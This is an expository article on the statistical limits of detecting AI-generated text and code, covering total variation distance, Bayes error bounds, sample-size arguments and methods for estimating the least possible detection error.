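Sadasivan and colleagues calculate that catching more than 90% of AI text with less than 1% false positives requires a TV above 0.89. A TV that high does not guarantee such a detector, however. Suppose people write one text 94.5% of the time and a second text 5.5% of the time, and the model does the reverse. The TV is 0.89 and the best accuracy is 94.5%, but a detector with a 1% false positive rate can flag the second text only 18% of the time it appears, so it catches only 17% of the model's output.

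### What readers lose

The optimal rule uses the exact text, but a reader forms an impression of it, and different texts can leave the same impression. Suppose a reader can only tell whether a text belongs to {A, D} or {B, C}. People write a text from {A, D} with probability 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, and the model does so with probability 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. Each impression is equally likely under both sources, so the reader performs at chance under any strategy. Other groupings preserve more of the difference between the sources.

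| What the reader can tell apart | TV between impressions | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All four texts | 0.4 | 70% |
| {A, B} from {C, D} | 0.4 | 70% |
| D from the other three | 0.3 | 65% |
| {A, C} from {B, D} | 0.2 | 60% |
| {A, D} from {B, C} | 0 | 50% |

Losing information can't raise TV. When two texts leave the same impression on a reader, the differences between their human and model probabilities are added together. If the model is more likely to produce one text and people are more likely to produce the other, the differences partly or wholly cancel out. If the same source is more likely to produce both, TV stays the same. Random variation in a reader's attention can't raise TV either. Schnell makes the same point about scores, which can lose some of the separation between the sources but can't add any.

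This rule applies only to the best possible classifier. When Oedingen and colleagues gave all their code the same layout, the best possible accuracy could not rise. A real classifier can sometimes improve after such a step, because removing irrelevant features makes it easier to learn from a limited number of examples.

Readers can also misuse the information they have. Someone who could tell all four texts apart but took C and D for human writing would be right only 30% of the time. A person's error rate therefore includes both errors caused by the overlap between the sources, which nobody can avoid, and errors that a different reader or a program might avoid.

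People can seem to beat the limit if they have extra information. A teacher who knows what the class has covered, or has read a student's earlier essays, is solving a different problem with its own TV and Bayes error. On a short test, a detector can also score above the limit by luck. A detector with a true accuracy of 70% gets at least 16 of 20 items right about a quarter of the time.

Programs can also miss information that is present in principle. Language models usually pick tokens with a pseudorandom generator, a program that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. With a 64-bit seed and a fixed prompt and settings, a model can produce at most about 18 billion billion different texts, a tiny fraction of all possible texts of even moderate length.

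Sadasivan and colleagues discuss an argument by Kirchenbauer and colleagues that a person would almost never write any of those exact texts. The true TV would then be close to 1, and the Bayes-optimal classifier, which has unlimited computing power, would make almost no errors.

In reply, they prove that a detector with realistic computing time could gain almost nothing from this difference, as long as the pseudorandom number generator is cryptographically secure and the detector doesn't know the seed. In practice, the relevant limit is therefore the one for a model that picks its tokens truly at random.

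### What a detector's score proves

Since no detector can beat the best accuracy of ½ × (1 + TV), any detector's accuracy sets a minimum for TV. If its true accuracy is a when the two sources are equally common, then

TV ≥ 2a − 1

Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, uses this inequality to explain why a classifier's high accuracy on a group of students proves that the group's writing differs from the AI's. Low accuracy suggests that the two may be similar but doesn't prove it, because the classifier may be a poor one.

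The same is true of human readers. In *TURING*, untrained readers were about 59% accurate, which implies a TV of at least 0.18. Two automatic detectors reached 88% on the same collection, which implies a TV of at least 0.76. The higher minimum is more informative because it limits the Bayes error on this collection to at most 12%, so most of the readers' 41% error rate was avoidable in principle.

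The gap between human and classifier accuracy is even larger for code. The 20 programmers in Oedingen and colleagues' study averaged 48.7%, which gives almost no information about the TV between human and ChatGPT code. Their best classifier reached 98.3%, which implies a TV of at least 0.966 for the collection it was tested on. The programmers therefore didn't fail because the two kinds of code were too similar to tell apart. Without the classifier's result, their score could easily have led to the wrong conclusion that detection was impossible.

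Human accuracy sets a lower bound on TV just as a classifier's accuracy does. The vote of five experienced readers in Russell and colleagues' study counts as a single detector, and its one error in 300 articles corresponds to a TV of at least 0.99. But this figure is estimated from a sample. If the 300 judgements were independent, the 95% interval for the vote's true accuracy would extend down to about 98.1%, which guarantees a TV of only 0.96.

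Scores below 50% are also informative, since reversing every answer turns an accuracy of 40% into 60%. Either score implies a TV of at least 0.2. Averaging a reader who scores 40% with one who scores 60% gives 50%, which hides this evidence, so researchers who publish only a group average can make two sources look more alike than the individual scores show.

The inequality requires equal numbers of human and model texts. If people wrote 90% of a collection, a detector that always answered "human" would have an accuracy of 90%, and the formula would wrongly give a TV of at least 0.8. In an unbalanced test, it is safer to use the difference between the true and false positive rates, which can't exceed TV at any base rate. For the detector that always answers "human", this difference is correctly zero. The bound on AUROC works in reverse as well:

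TV ≥ 1 − √[2 × (1 − AUROC)]

An AUROC of 0.9 therefore implies a TV of at least 0.55.

All of these minimums apply to the texts in the test, including any artefacts. In one of the collections that Voznyuk and Grabovoy examined, a program that only looked for a double space would be about 99% accurate, which implies a TV of at least 0.98. The two sets of files are that different, but this TV doesn't measure how well an ideal detector could tell the writing itself apart.

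## How the limit changes with length, sample size and source

The Bayes error depends on the distributions of human and machine writing, and either can change. A newer model may write more like people, which would bring the distributions closer together. A longer text, or a second text from the same source, gives a detector more evidence. Some researchers conclude that reliable detection may become impossible as models write more like people, while others reply that it is nearly always possible with enough text.

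### The impossibility argument

In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan and colleagues assume that the TV between a model's output and a given body of human writing it imitates shrinks as models become more advanced. Their upper bound on AUROC falls as TV falls, so under this assumption even the best possible detector gets worse as models improve, and at a TV of zero it can only guess. The argument holds the amount of text fixed and doesn't cover models with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that a developer adds to the output and that can keep TV high.

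The bound is a theorem, but the claim that TV falls as models improve is empirical. Sadasivan and colleagues tested it in two ways. First, they invented a language of three-token texts with known probabilities, trained small neural networks on 20,000 samples, and calculated the exact TV between each network's output and the language. Larger networks had lower TV. Second, they compared the output of four sizes of GPT-2 with the kind of web text it had learned from. There are too many possible texts to estimate each one's probability, so they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared only the sequences of groups. TV again fell as the models grew.

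This is weak evidence about current chat models. Sorting thousands of tokens into five groups hides most differences in word choice, so the true TV may not have fallen in the same way. The models in both tests were also trained only to imitate their data. Chat models are further trained on human preferences, and Xu and Zubiaga's mixed results suggest that this can make detection either easier or harder.

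Sadasivan and colleagues also found that automatically rewriting AI text made a wide range of existing detectors less reliable. Those experiments don't show how much less reliable rewriting would make the best possible detector.

*Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) takes the argument further and calls detection "a transient phenomenon" that will end once models come close enough to human writing. It describes this convergence as the goal of training, which is true of initial training but not of the later stages. The paper's subtitle makes a much weaker claim, that perfect detection is impossible. This holds whenever TV is below 1, even if a detector could be right 99% of the time.

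### What more samples add

Chakraborty and colleagues reply that a detector often has more than one text to work with. Someone who suspects that a social media account is a bot can read hundreds of its posts. The relevant TV is then between collections of n posts. It can't fall as n grows, because a detector could always ignore the extra posts. If the posts are independent draws from one source and the TV for a single post is above zero, the TV for the collection approaches 1 as n grows.

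The proof uses a simple detector. Let δ be the TV for a single sample. Then there is a set of texts, A, such that people write a text from A with some probability p and the model does so with probability p + δ. The detector counts how many of the n samples belong to A and labels the samples machine-generated if the count is above n(p + δ/2), which is halfway between the counts expected from people and from the model.

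For the detector to make a mistake, the count has to miss its expected value by at least nδ/2. The Chernoff bound limits how often a count of independent events can stray that far:

false positive rate ≤ exp(−nδ²/2)

share of model collections missed ≤ exp(−nδ²/2)

The true positive rate therefore exceeds the false positive rate by at least 1 − 2exp(−nδ²/2). No detector's gap can be larger than TV, so

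TV for n samples ≥ 1 − 2exp(−nδ²/2)

Take a δ of 0.1, where the best possible accuracy on a single sample is 55%. A TV of 0.9 would allow 95% accuracy. The bound guarantees it once exp(−nδ²/2) is at most 0.05:

n ≥ 2 × ln(20) / 0.1² ≈ 600

Chakraborty and colleagues prove only that this many samples are enough, though they word their theorem as if that many were required. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (Wu, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper limit of 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ on the TV for n independent samples, which implies a minimum number of samples. With a δ of 0.1, at least 22 samples are necessary to reach a TV of 0.9.

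The true number depends on how the two sources differ, even when δ is the same. For example, two pairs of sources can both have a δ of 0.1. In the first pair, both sources produce the same text 90% of the time, and the other 10% of the time people write something the model never would and the model writes something people never would. A single sample from that 10% identifies the source. In the second pair, there are only two possible texts, and people write the first one 55% of the time while the model writes it 45% of the time, so each sample is only slight evidence.

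| Independent samples | TV guaranteed by the proof | TV with slight evidence every time | TV with rare giveaways |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing useful | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 22 | Nothing useful | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| 100 | Nothing useful | 0.68 | Above 0.99 |
| 270 | 0.48 | 0.90 | Above 0.99 |
| 600 | 0.90 | 0.99 | Above 0.99 |

A 500-word essay has perhaps 25 sentences. If they were independent samples, the best possible accuracy on the essay would be 69% for the pair with slight evidence and 96% for the pair with giveaways.

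Chakraborty and colleagues also found that a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 on single passages to 0.97 on pairs of passages from the same source. This gain is larger than independence alone would explain. If the classifier's scores followed normal curves of equal width, a second independent passage would raise the AUROC only to about 0.81. Pairing can also put the same passage in both the training and test sets unless researchers prevent it, and that overlap would inflate the result.

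### Sentences, posts and functions are not independent

The proof applies only if all the samples come from the same source and, once that source is fixed, knowing one sample does not help to predict the next.

Sentences in a document fail the second requirement because they are not independent. A sentence about a planet makes "orbit" more likely in the next one, whether a person or a machine is writing. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their theorem to documents made up of several topics. Within a topic, each new sentence resembles the average of the earlier ones to a degree ρ, which is 0 for independent sentences and 1 for complete dependence. This dependence adds extra terms to the number of sentences that suffices for detection. They conclude that detection is still possible for any δ above zero, but they treat the extra terms as fixed. A longer document also has more dependent sentences,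 and for a long document on a single topic, the bound gives no guarantee once ρ is above δ/2, which is only 0.05 in the example.

Posts from one human account are not independent samples of human writing, because one person writes them all. Suppose that 10% of people write exactly like the model and everyone else writes differently. If an account belongs to one of the 10%, no number of posts will distinguish it from a bot. TV therefore can't rise above 0.9, and a detector that catches every bot has to flag at least 10% of human accounts. If each post came from a new random person instead, TV would approach 1 as the number of posts grew.

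Functions in one repository share naming conventions, a formatter and often copied code. Several people may have written them, and some of those people may have used a model for only a few functions, so the samples may not even have a common source. A small correlation does a lot of damage here. Suppose the correlation between any two functions' membership of A is 0.05. The share of 600 functions that fall in A then varies as much as it would among

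600 / (1 + 599 × 0.05) ≈ 19

independent functions. For the counting detector in the proof, even an enormous repository would be worth no more than 20. A detector that learned the project's conventions first might do better.

### Perplexity and the error rate

Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2020), in *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models*, treated detection as a statistical test between human writing and the output of one known model. If the false positive rate is fixed and tokens are independent, the share of model texts that the test misses shrinks roughly in proportion to exp(−nD). Here n is the number of tokens, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the human-to-model likelihood ratio per token of human text.

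D has a simple connection to the model's perplexity on human text:

D = ln(model's perplexity) − ln(lowest possible perplexity)

A better model is harder to detect at any given length, but more text still helps. A model that matched the human probabilities exactly would have the lowest possible perplexity. If that value were 19 and a real model's perplexity were 20, each extra token would multiply the share of misses by about 19/20, and 100 tokens would multiply it by about 0.006. For a better model with a perplexity of 19.5, 100 tokens would multiply it by about 0.07. These invented figures show how quickly errors decline, but actual error rates also depend on factors that change more slowly with length.

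Nobody knows the lowest possible perplexity of human writing, so the formula can't give a real error rate. It also assumes that the model samples from its full probability distribution. Under top-k sampling, the model can't produce some of the tokens that people use, which makes D infinite.

Treating tokens as independent can make the test harder, although Varshney and colleagues argue that it only makes the test easier and that their result is therefore a limit for real text as well. For example, if people always alternated the tokens A and B while a model picked between them at random, the token frequencies would be identical and only the order would separate the sources. Varshney and colleagues do extend their result to dependent text, but only if it is stationary and ergodic, meaning that its statistics don't drift and that all of them appear in any one text that is long enough. A population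 of different writers violates the second condition, because no single person's text shows how everyone writes. A further result, on the best model of a given type, depends on a conjecture.

Newer work needs fewer assumptions about the model. At each position, a model's probabilities determine the surprise of the actual next token and the expected surprise, averaged over all possible next tokens. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai, 2024) proves that in long model-written texts the average actual surprise converges to the average expected surprise, without assuming that the text is stationary. At each token, the difference between actual and expected surprise is zero on average given the preceding text, so the differences tend to cancel out even though the tokens depend on each other. *AdaDetectGPT* (2025) uses a theorem about sequences of such differences to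 set its detection threshold.

*A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari, 2025) uses this convergence in a test that attributes a text to a model if the two averages are close. The paper proves that both kinds of error fall exponentially with length, provided that the averages stay at least a minimum distance apart for text from any other source. This condition is stronger than a TV above zero. If a person and a model differed only in their opening sentences, TV would be above zero, but further text would add no evidence. The test would also miss any difference between a person's writing and the model's that left the two averages equal.

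### No single human or model distribution

All of these results depend on which sources count as "human" and "model". Schnell objects that there is no standard distribution of human writing, since a mathematician proving a lemma and a novelist revising a paragraph are hardly drawing from the same one. A model doesn't have a single distribution either, because its output depends on its version, instructions and settings. A general-purpose detector has to work for every plausible pair of human and model sources, and a large TV for one pair doesn't guarantee a large TV for the others.

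Schnell illustrates this with two studies of student essays. Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers, and the average false positive rate was 61.3%. After ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6%, because several detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI. Jiang and colleagues built detectors specifically for essays from the Graduate Record Examination, a US admissions test. They reported near-perfect results and no disadvantage for non-native speakers.

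Garland works out what a varied population means for false accusations. If some share of students write within a TV of δ of the model, then for any detector

average false positive rate ≥ share of such students × (true positive rate − δ)

With a share of 10%, a δ of 0.05 and a true positive rate of 80%, the detector flags at least 7.5% of honest essays. The limit is stricter for a university that wants to protect every student. If no student may face a false positive rate above 1%, and the student closest to the model is at a TV of 0.05, the detector can catch at most 6% of the model's essays, even if models never improve.

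The inequalities are correct, but the 10% is an illustration. Garland argues that 5–20% is realistic, partly because of the 61.3% error rate that Liang and colleagues found. But high error rates from poor detectors don't show that the texts overlap, and the results from Jiang and colleagues suggest that a better detector could separate many essays like those Liang and colleagues tested. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram flagged every passage that models had written from a plain prompt and none by the 99 human authors. It would have flagged at least 95% of the passages by any author whose writing was within a TV of 0.05 of those models' output. Probably fewer than 3% of comparable authors therefore write that much like a model, although the share could be higher among students.

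### Genre, prompt and generator

A narrow task can make human and machine text more alike. Garland contrasts a 500-word summary of a set article, which leaves students and models little freedom, with an essay on personal experience, which leaves much more. Radvand and colleagues measured a similar effect. They had models continue human texts from the first 30 tokens and held the false positive rate at 1% or less. With the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen, their test detected all of the generated news articles and stories but only 72% of the generated Wikipedia-style passages. It also typically approached its 150-token performance after 20 to 30 tokens of news or fiction, but needed 50 to 100 tokens of Wikipedia-style text.

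The prompt can change TV as much as the model does. In Epoch AI's test, for instance, Pangram missed imitations of particular authors more often than plain AI passages. If a model is asked to repeat a human paragraph word for word and does so, no detector can tell the copy from the original.

Detecting text from one known model is also a different problem from detecting text from any model. *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (2026) addresses the second problem and treats the AI source as a mixture of many models. The TV between human writing and a mixture is never larger than the average TV for the individual models, and it can be much smaller. Suppose people use "crucial" in 10% of their paragraphs, one model uses it in 20% and another never does. In an equal mixture of the two models, 10% of paragraphs also contain the word, so finding it in a single paragraph is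 no evidence of AI writing. Over 50 paragraphs from the same source, the word would appear about five times in human writing, ten times in the first model's and never in the second's, so the count would help identify AI writing.

### Texts with more than one author

When a person and a model both worked on a text, TV depends on the rule that assigns the label. For example, GPT-5.6 Pro suggested structures for Schnell's own paper and wrote parts of the early drafts, then Schnell rewrote most sections and asked another model to edit some of the language. The paper may count as AI-written if the rule requires only some of the words to be a model's, but as human-written if the rule requires most of them to be.

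Detection is also harder when supposedly machine-written material is partly human. In the bound by Wu and colleagues, a human share of α reduces the effective δ to (1 − α)δ. If half of the material is human, the number of independent samples that guarantees a TV of 0.9 rises from about 600 to about 2,400.

Longer text stops helping detection in the worst case once an editor has replaced enough of the model's tokens. Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026), in *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, find the exact threshold, assuming that each token depends on a limited number of earlier ones. Suppose the model is never more than 1.25 times as likely as a particular human writer to choose a given token in a given context. An editor who replaces 1 − 1/1.25, or 20%, of the tokens can then reproduce that writer's distribution exactly. At 20% or more, the worst-case false positive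 rate and the worst-case miss rate add up to at least 1, however long the text is. Below 20%, if 1.25 is the lowest such limit for any human writer, a suitable test can drive both rates towards zero as the text gets longer.

Ordinary editors don't know these probabilities, so detection usually still works after more editing than the worst case allows. As a practical defence, Li and colleagues also suggest limiting how strongly any one token can count as evidence of a human author. In tests where human text replaced 20% of the machine text at random places, this raised Binoculars' detection rate by 27 percentage points at a false positive rate of 5%.

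### Short and tightly specified code

TV can be close to zero for code, because a strict specification may have very few sensible solutions. Suppose an exercise asks for a function that returns the larger of two numbers, with the name and layout fixed. If 80% of the students' answers and 85% of the model's use the same line of code, the two sources overlap by at least 0.8. TV is then at most 0.2, and no detector can be more than 60% accurate on a single answer.

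Ten independent exercises of this kind could raise TV to at most 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 0.89. But if each specification allowed only one answer, TV would be zero for every exercise and would stay zero however many were combined.

Classifiers can tell human code from model code even when both are correct. The best ones were almost always right on Oedingen and colleagues' tested solutions, and even on Xu and colleagues' short functions. Detection is most likely to be impossible when the code is only a line or two long, or when the assignment dictates the names and structure.

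### What each side has established

Sadasivan and colleagues established a limit on detection for any given pair of sources and amount of text. They did not show that current models are near it, and the automatic detectors in *TURING*, for example, did too well for the total variation distance (TV) to be small on that collection. Chakraborty and colleagues established that enough independent samples make any fixed difference above zero detectable, though a real document or account may not supply that many. Schnell rightly sees no contradiction between the two results.

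When each sample offers only slight evidence, detectability depends roughly on nδ². If a new model cuts δ from 0.1 to 0.01, the number of samples that guarantees a TV of 0.9 rises from 600 to 60,000. An account that posts every day may eventually supply more evidence, but a homework essay stays about the same length. The impossibility argument is therefore a bigger problem for teachers than for social media companies, if δ does keep falling.

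The diversity of human writing supports arguments both for and against reliable detection. Chakraborty and colleagues expect it to keep TV above zero, because a model would have to match a very wide range of writers to reproduce the whole population. Garland points out that the same range makes it more likely that some individual writes very much like the model. Both can be true, in which case a detector could be accurate on average but repeatedly mislabel the same few people's writing as machine-generated.

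## Estimating the least possible error from data

The Bayes error is easy to calculate from a table of probabilities for four texts, but nobody has such a table for real writing. Schnell treats the two sets of probabilities as a thought experiment and does not expect anyone to estimate them exactly. Several methods work without them. On real text, these methods can show that the Bayes error is low, but none can reliably show that it is high.

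### Why nobody can calculate it directly

Counting answers is enough to estimate the Bayes error for very short code. If 1,000 students and 1,000 runs of a model all complete the same one-line exercise, the share of each group's answers that use a particular line is a good estimate of that line's probability for that source. Adding up the smaller of the two shares for every line gives the overlap, and half of the overlap is the Bayes error when the two sources are equally common.

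Counting doesn't work for essays, because practically no 500-word essay occurs twice. It would find no overlap between the human and the model essays, and so would put the Bayes error at zero even if the two sources were identical. Collecting more essays would hardly help. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (Price, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites a result on how many finished samples it takes just to test whether two sources are the same. For texts made up of n yes/no choices, the number grows in proportion to 2^(n/2), which is about a million billion for 100 choices.

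Anyone who runs an open model can calculate the probability that it would produce a given text by multiplying the probabilities it assigns to successive tokens. Many commercial models don't provide these probabilities, however. The result also depends on the prompt, which a teacher with only the finished essay doesn't know. Human writing has no token probabilities to multiply, so its probability can't be calculated this way.

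### Held-out accuracy

The simplest method is to train a classifier and use its error rate on new items as an upper limit for the Bayes error. Oedingen and colleagues' best classifier was 98.28% accurate, which puts the Bayes error of their collection at about 1.7% or less.

That limit has some sampling error. Each test set contained about 6,300 pieces of code, and if these were independent, the 95% interval for the classifier's error would run from about 1.4% to 2.0%, so 2% is a more cautious limit. The results from the ten splits agree closely, but this doesn't show how much the result would change with a new collection, because all ten splits came from the same collection.

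Held-out accuracy gives no lower limit on the Bayes error, which could be 1.5% or zero for this collection. For the same code in a uniform layout, the upper limit is 6.0%, but a better classifier might lower that limit.

A weaker classifier gives a correct but looser upper limit on the Bayes error. On the original code, the limit from naive Bayes is about 12%.

The 1.7% also reflects any dataset artefacts. If the classifier used a difference between websites, the Bayes error for code from a single website could be much higher.

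### Nearest neighbours

Thomas Cover and Peter Hart's 1967 theorem on the nearest-neighbour rule also gives a lower limit. The rule gives each new item the label of the most similar item in a labelled collection.

Suppose the neighbour is so similar that both items have the same probability c of being model-written. The rule makes an error if one of the two is human-written and the other model-written, which happens with probability 2c(1 − c). The optimal rule's error on such an item is r, the smaller of c and 1 − c. The nearest-neighbour error is therefore 2r(1 − r), which is never less than r and never more than twice r. Averaging over all items gives

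Bayes error ≤ long-run nearest-neighbour error ≤ 2 × Bayes error × (1 − Bayes error)

Solving the second inequality for the Bayes error gives the lower limit:

Bayes error ≥ ½ × [1 − √(1 − 2 × nearest-neighbour error)]

A long-run nearest-neighbour error of 10% thus means the Bayes error is between about 5.3% and 10%. It is at the lower end when every item is equally uncertain, with r at about 5.3%, and at the upper end when 80% of the items are certain and the other 20% are equally likely to have come from either source.

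Cover and Hart's proof required conditions on how the items are distributed. *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination* (Devroye, 1981) proved the result for all distributions. The result still describes long-run error, which assumes an unlimited supply of labelled items. For a particular finite collection, *Bounds on the Classification Error of the Nearest Neighbor Rule* adds a term to the upper bound on the rule's error.

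For text, that extra error can be large. The essay most similar to a given essay about volcanoes is probably another essay about volcanoes, whether a person or a machine wrote it. In *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality*, Theisen, Wang and colleagues (2021) describe the same problem for most methods that estimate the distance between two sources by looking for other items within a small distance ε. If d numbers describe each item, these methods need on the order of (1/ε)^d samples, which is ten billion when ε is 0.1 and d is ten. Oedingen and colleagues' best classifier used 1,536 numbers per piece of code.

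When neighbours are too far away, the upper limit remains valid because no classifier can have a lower error than the Bayes error, but the lower limit fails. If the rule were wrong on 30% of the code for this reason, the formula would give a lower limit of about 18%, although another classifier has already shown that the Bayes error is about 2% or less. The estimate would also depend on how the researchers measured similarity. Theisen and colleagues prove that a reversible transformation of the data leaves the Bayes error unchanged, but such a transformation can change which item is nearest.

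*Rates of Convergence for Nearest Neighbor Classification* (2014) describes a common variant that uses more neighbours as the collection grows. This can bring the error closer to the Bayes error, but only if there are enough close neighbours.

### Human ratings and model probabilities together

Close neighbours are much easier to find if each text is reduced to two numbers. Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, point out that the text's probabilities under the human source and under the model are enough in principle. When the two sources are equally common, the optimal rule is to choose the one that gives the text the higher probability.

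HUSE (Human Unified with Statistical Evaluation) gets the second number from the model and a substitute for the first from human raters. Raters suit this task because they know what people tend to write, but they can't know which sentences a model is unable to produce. The HUSE score is twice the lowest possible error of a classifier that uses only these two features, on equal numbers of human and model texts. If the features were perfect, the score would equal 1 − TV, so 0 would mean no overlap and 1 would mean identical sources.

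For each task, Hashimoto and colleagues took 100 human-written and 100 model-written sentences. Twenty crowd workers rated how typical each sentence was, on a six-point scale from "invalid" to "very typical", but were not asked who had written it. The researchers used two features for each sentence, its average rating and the model's log-probability for it divided by its length. After scaling both features to the same spread, they removed one sentence at a time and classified it by the labels of its 16 nearest neighbours among the rest. The HUSE score is twice the share of sentences misclassified. At the stated pay of one dollar for 25 ratings, the 4,000 ratings for a task would cost about $160.

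They also calculated the error from the ratings alone. The table converts the published scores into error rates and the minimum TV they imply.

| Task and sampling method | Error from ratings alone | Error from both features | Implied minimum TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines, temperature 1.0 | 29% | 26.5% | 0.47 |
| News headlines, temperature 0.7 | 46% | 13% | 0.74 |
| Story endings, temperature 1.0 | 7.5% | 3% | 0.94 |
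| Story endings, retrieved from the training data | 23.5% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Chat replies, temperature 1.0 | 28% | 28% | 0.44 |
| Chat replies, temperature 0.7 | 46% | 24.5% | 0.51 |
| News sentences, temperature 1.0 | 44% | 43% | 0.14 |

Lowering the temperature made the headlines look much more typical to the raters. A classifier using only their ratings could barely separate these headlines from human ones, but adding the model's probabilities cut its error from 46% to 13%. For example, raters found the human headline "NFL's Bills shake up front office" exactly as typical as the model's version, but the model was extremely unlikely to write it, because "front office" is an unusual way to refer to a team's president and general manager.

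The retrieval system is an extreme case. For each story, it always returned the closest match from a collection of human-written endings. Because it could give only one ending per story, a detector built with knowledge of the system could distinguish its answers from new human endings without error, even though people had written both.

HUSE assumes that typicality ratings track how likely people are to write a sentence. Hashimoto and colleagues tested this on short Reddit comments, some of which recur often enough for their frequency to be measured. The average rating correlated at 0.92 with the logarithm of a comment's frequency. This strongly supports the assumption for short comments, but nobody can repeat the check on 500-word essays, because they don't recur. Raters would also struggle to say which of two competent essays on the same subject is more typical.

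If the assumption fails, HUSE is too high. Any classifier can have a high error even when the sources differ, though a low error does show a difference, apart from sampling error. Hashimoto and colleagues call the news sentences nearly indistinguishable from human ones, but their 43% error is only an upper limit on the least possible error. That figure, based on 200 sentences, also has a margin of about seven points either way.

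The paper also states that HUSE never does worse than human classification. In theory, this is true of a classifier that uses only the typicality ratings. An experienced reader who knows which words the model overuses could still beat HUSE, because a typicality rating may not capture that knowledge. HUSE requires the model's probabilities, which rules out many commercial models.

### Soft labels

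Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, estimate the Bayes error without using the items at all. They need only a soft label for each item, which here is the probability c that a model wrote it. Since the optimal rule's error on an item is the smaller of c and 1 − c, the estimate is a simple average:

estimated Bayes error = average of min(c, 1 − c)

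In the earlier example with four texts and equally common sources, A, B, C and D have soft labels of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and each makes up a quarter of the items. Their lowest possible error rates are 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The average of these is 0.3, which matches the Bayes error of 30%. With 1,000 exact soft labels from random items, the estimate would be within about two percentage points of the true Bayes error at least 95% of the time.

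Exact soft labels are rarely available, so Ishida and colleagues also use votes. If 40 of 50 people say that a picture shows an animal, they set c to 0.8. This works if each vote is like a random draw from the true probabilities, because errors in the vote share then average out to zero.

Readers' votes on authorship don't meet this condition. Suppose a huge number of programmers voted on every piece of code in Oedingen and colleagues' collection and split evenly each time. Every c would be 0.5, and the estimated Bayes error would be 50%, although a classifier's results show that the true value is about 2% or less. The votes measure the programmers' uncertainty, which can be large even when the code contains plenty of evidence. Adding voters would only make that measurement more precise.

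With fewer voters, the estimate depends on how many there are. If everyone guesses, the code has no effect on the estimate. A single vote per item gives an estimate of zero, because c is always 0 or 1, while five votes give about 31% on average and 20 votes about 41%. Votes can also make a hard task look easy. If a person and a model were equally likely to have written a text, but every reader confidently attributed it to a person, the text would contribute zero to the estimate instead of the correct 50%.

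Ishida and colleagues found a similar problem with pictures. They used about 50 votes per image for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and found that an existing classifier's error was below their estimate of the Bayes error. With enough test images, that can't happen if the estimate is right. They suggest that the voters saw only shrunken versions of the photographs and were less certain than whoever had made the original labels. When they tested the classifier on labels drawn from the votes, its error was about equal to the estimate or slightly above it. The votes had measured how predictable the voters' answers were, and votes on authorship would likewise measure how well someone could predict a reader's opinion.

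Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, try to correct distorted soft labels using each item's true label. Their preferred method, isotonic calibration, sorts the items by soft label and replaces the soft labels with the non-decreasing sequence of probabilities that best fits the true labels. If the original soft labels rank the items correctly, the estimate approaches the Bayes error as the number of items grows. For reader votes, a correct ranking means that whenever one text is more likely than another to be machine-generated, more readers suspect it.

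Untrained readers are unlikely to rank texts that well, since many rely on misleading cues such as grammatical mistakes. Calibration also doesn't guarantee a good estimate. Ushio and colleagues give the example of two perfectly separable classes of equal size. A soft label of 0.5 for every item is perfectly calibrated, because half the items belong to each class, but it gives an estimated Bayes error of 50% when the true error is zero. Calibrated votes estimate the lowest error possible from the votes alone, much like the ratings-only column in the HUSE table.

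A classifier's own probabilities aren't a safe substitute either. In most of Ishida and colleagues' tests on artificial data, a neural network trained on ordinary labels was overconfident, so the estimate from its probabilities was below the true Bayes error.

### Two sources with known probabilities

Exact soft labels do exist if both sources are language models with known probabilities. Price and colleagues show how to estimate the TV between two such models, P and Q. They generate many texts from P, calculate the probability of each text under both models, and average the following quantity:

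TV = average over texts from P of max(0, 1 − Q(x)/P(x))

The formula works because each text x occurs with probability P(x). Multiplying this by max(0, 1 − Q(x)/P(x)) gives max(0, P(x) − Q(x)), and summing this over all texts gives TV. In the four-text example, where P is the human distribution, texts A and B contribute 0.3 and 0.1, and C and D contribute nothing, so TV is 0.4. Ishida and colleagues' soft-label method leads to the same formula when the sources are equally common, because c is then a function of the ratio Q(x)/P(x).

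Every value in the average lies between 0 and 1, so the number of texts needed doesn't depend on their length. About 740 texts are enough to estimate TV to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, and therefore the Bayes error to within 2.5 percentage points. Price and colleagues have another method for services that hide their probabilities but let users sample the next token after any chosen beginning. For texts of 200 tokens and a choice of 20 tokens at each step, it takes roughly 4,000 times as many queries, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

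Price and colleagues used their method to compare two programs that run the same model, because small numerical differences can change its output. Repeated requests for the same probability can also return slightly different values. This noise makes a model appear to differ from itself until enough repetitions average it out.

Known sources would also let researchers check how close a detector comes to the limit. Theisen and colleagues did this with artificial images whose Bayes error they could calculate and adjust. Good classifiers came close to the limit when the classes were easy to separate, but fell further short of it as the classes overlapped more. If the same is true of text, held-out accuracy is a much less reliable guide to the Bayes error on hard detection tasks than on easy ones.

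To estimate the Bayes error of real images, Theisen and colleagues fitted a mathematical model to each class and calculated the exact Bayes error of the fitted models. That error can differ from the Bayes error of the real images. For six of the 11 image collections they tested, the estimate was higher than an error rate a classifier had already achieved. For CIFAR-10, the estimate was 2.46%, but a classifier had achieved 0.3%. At the time, they knew of no significant work that had accurately fitted this kind of model to the classes in language data.

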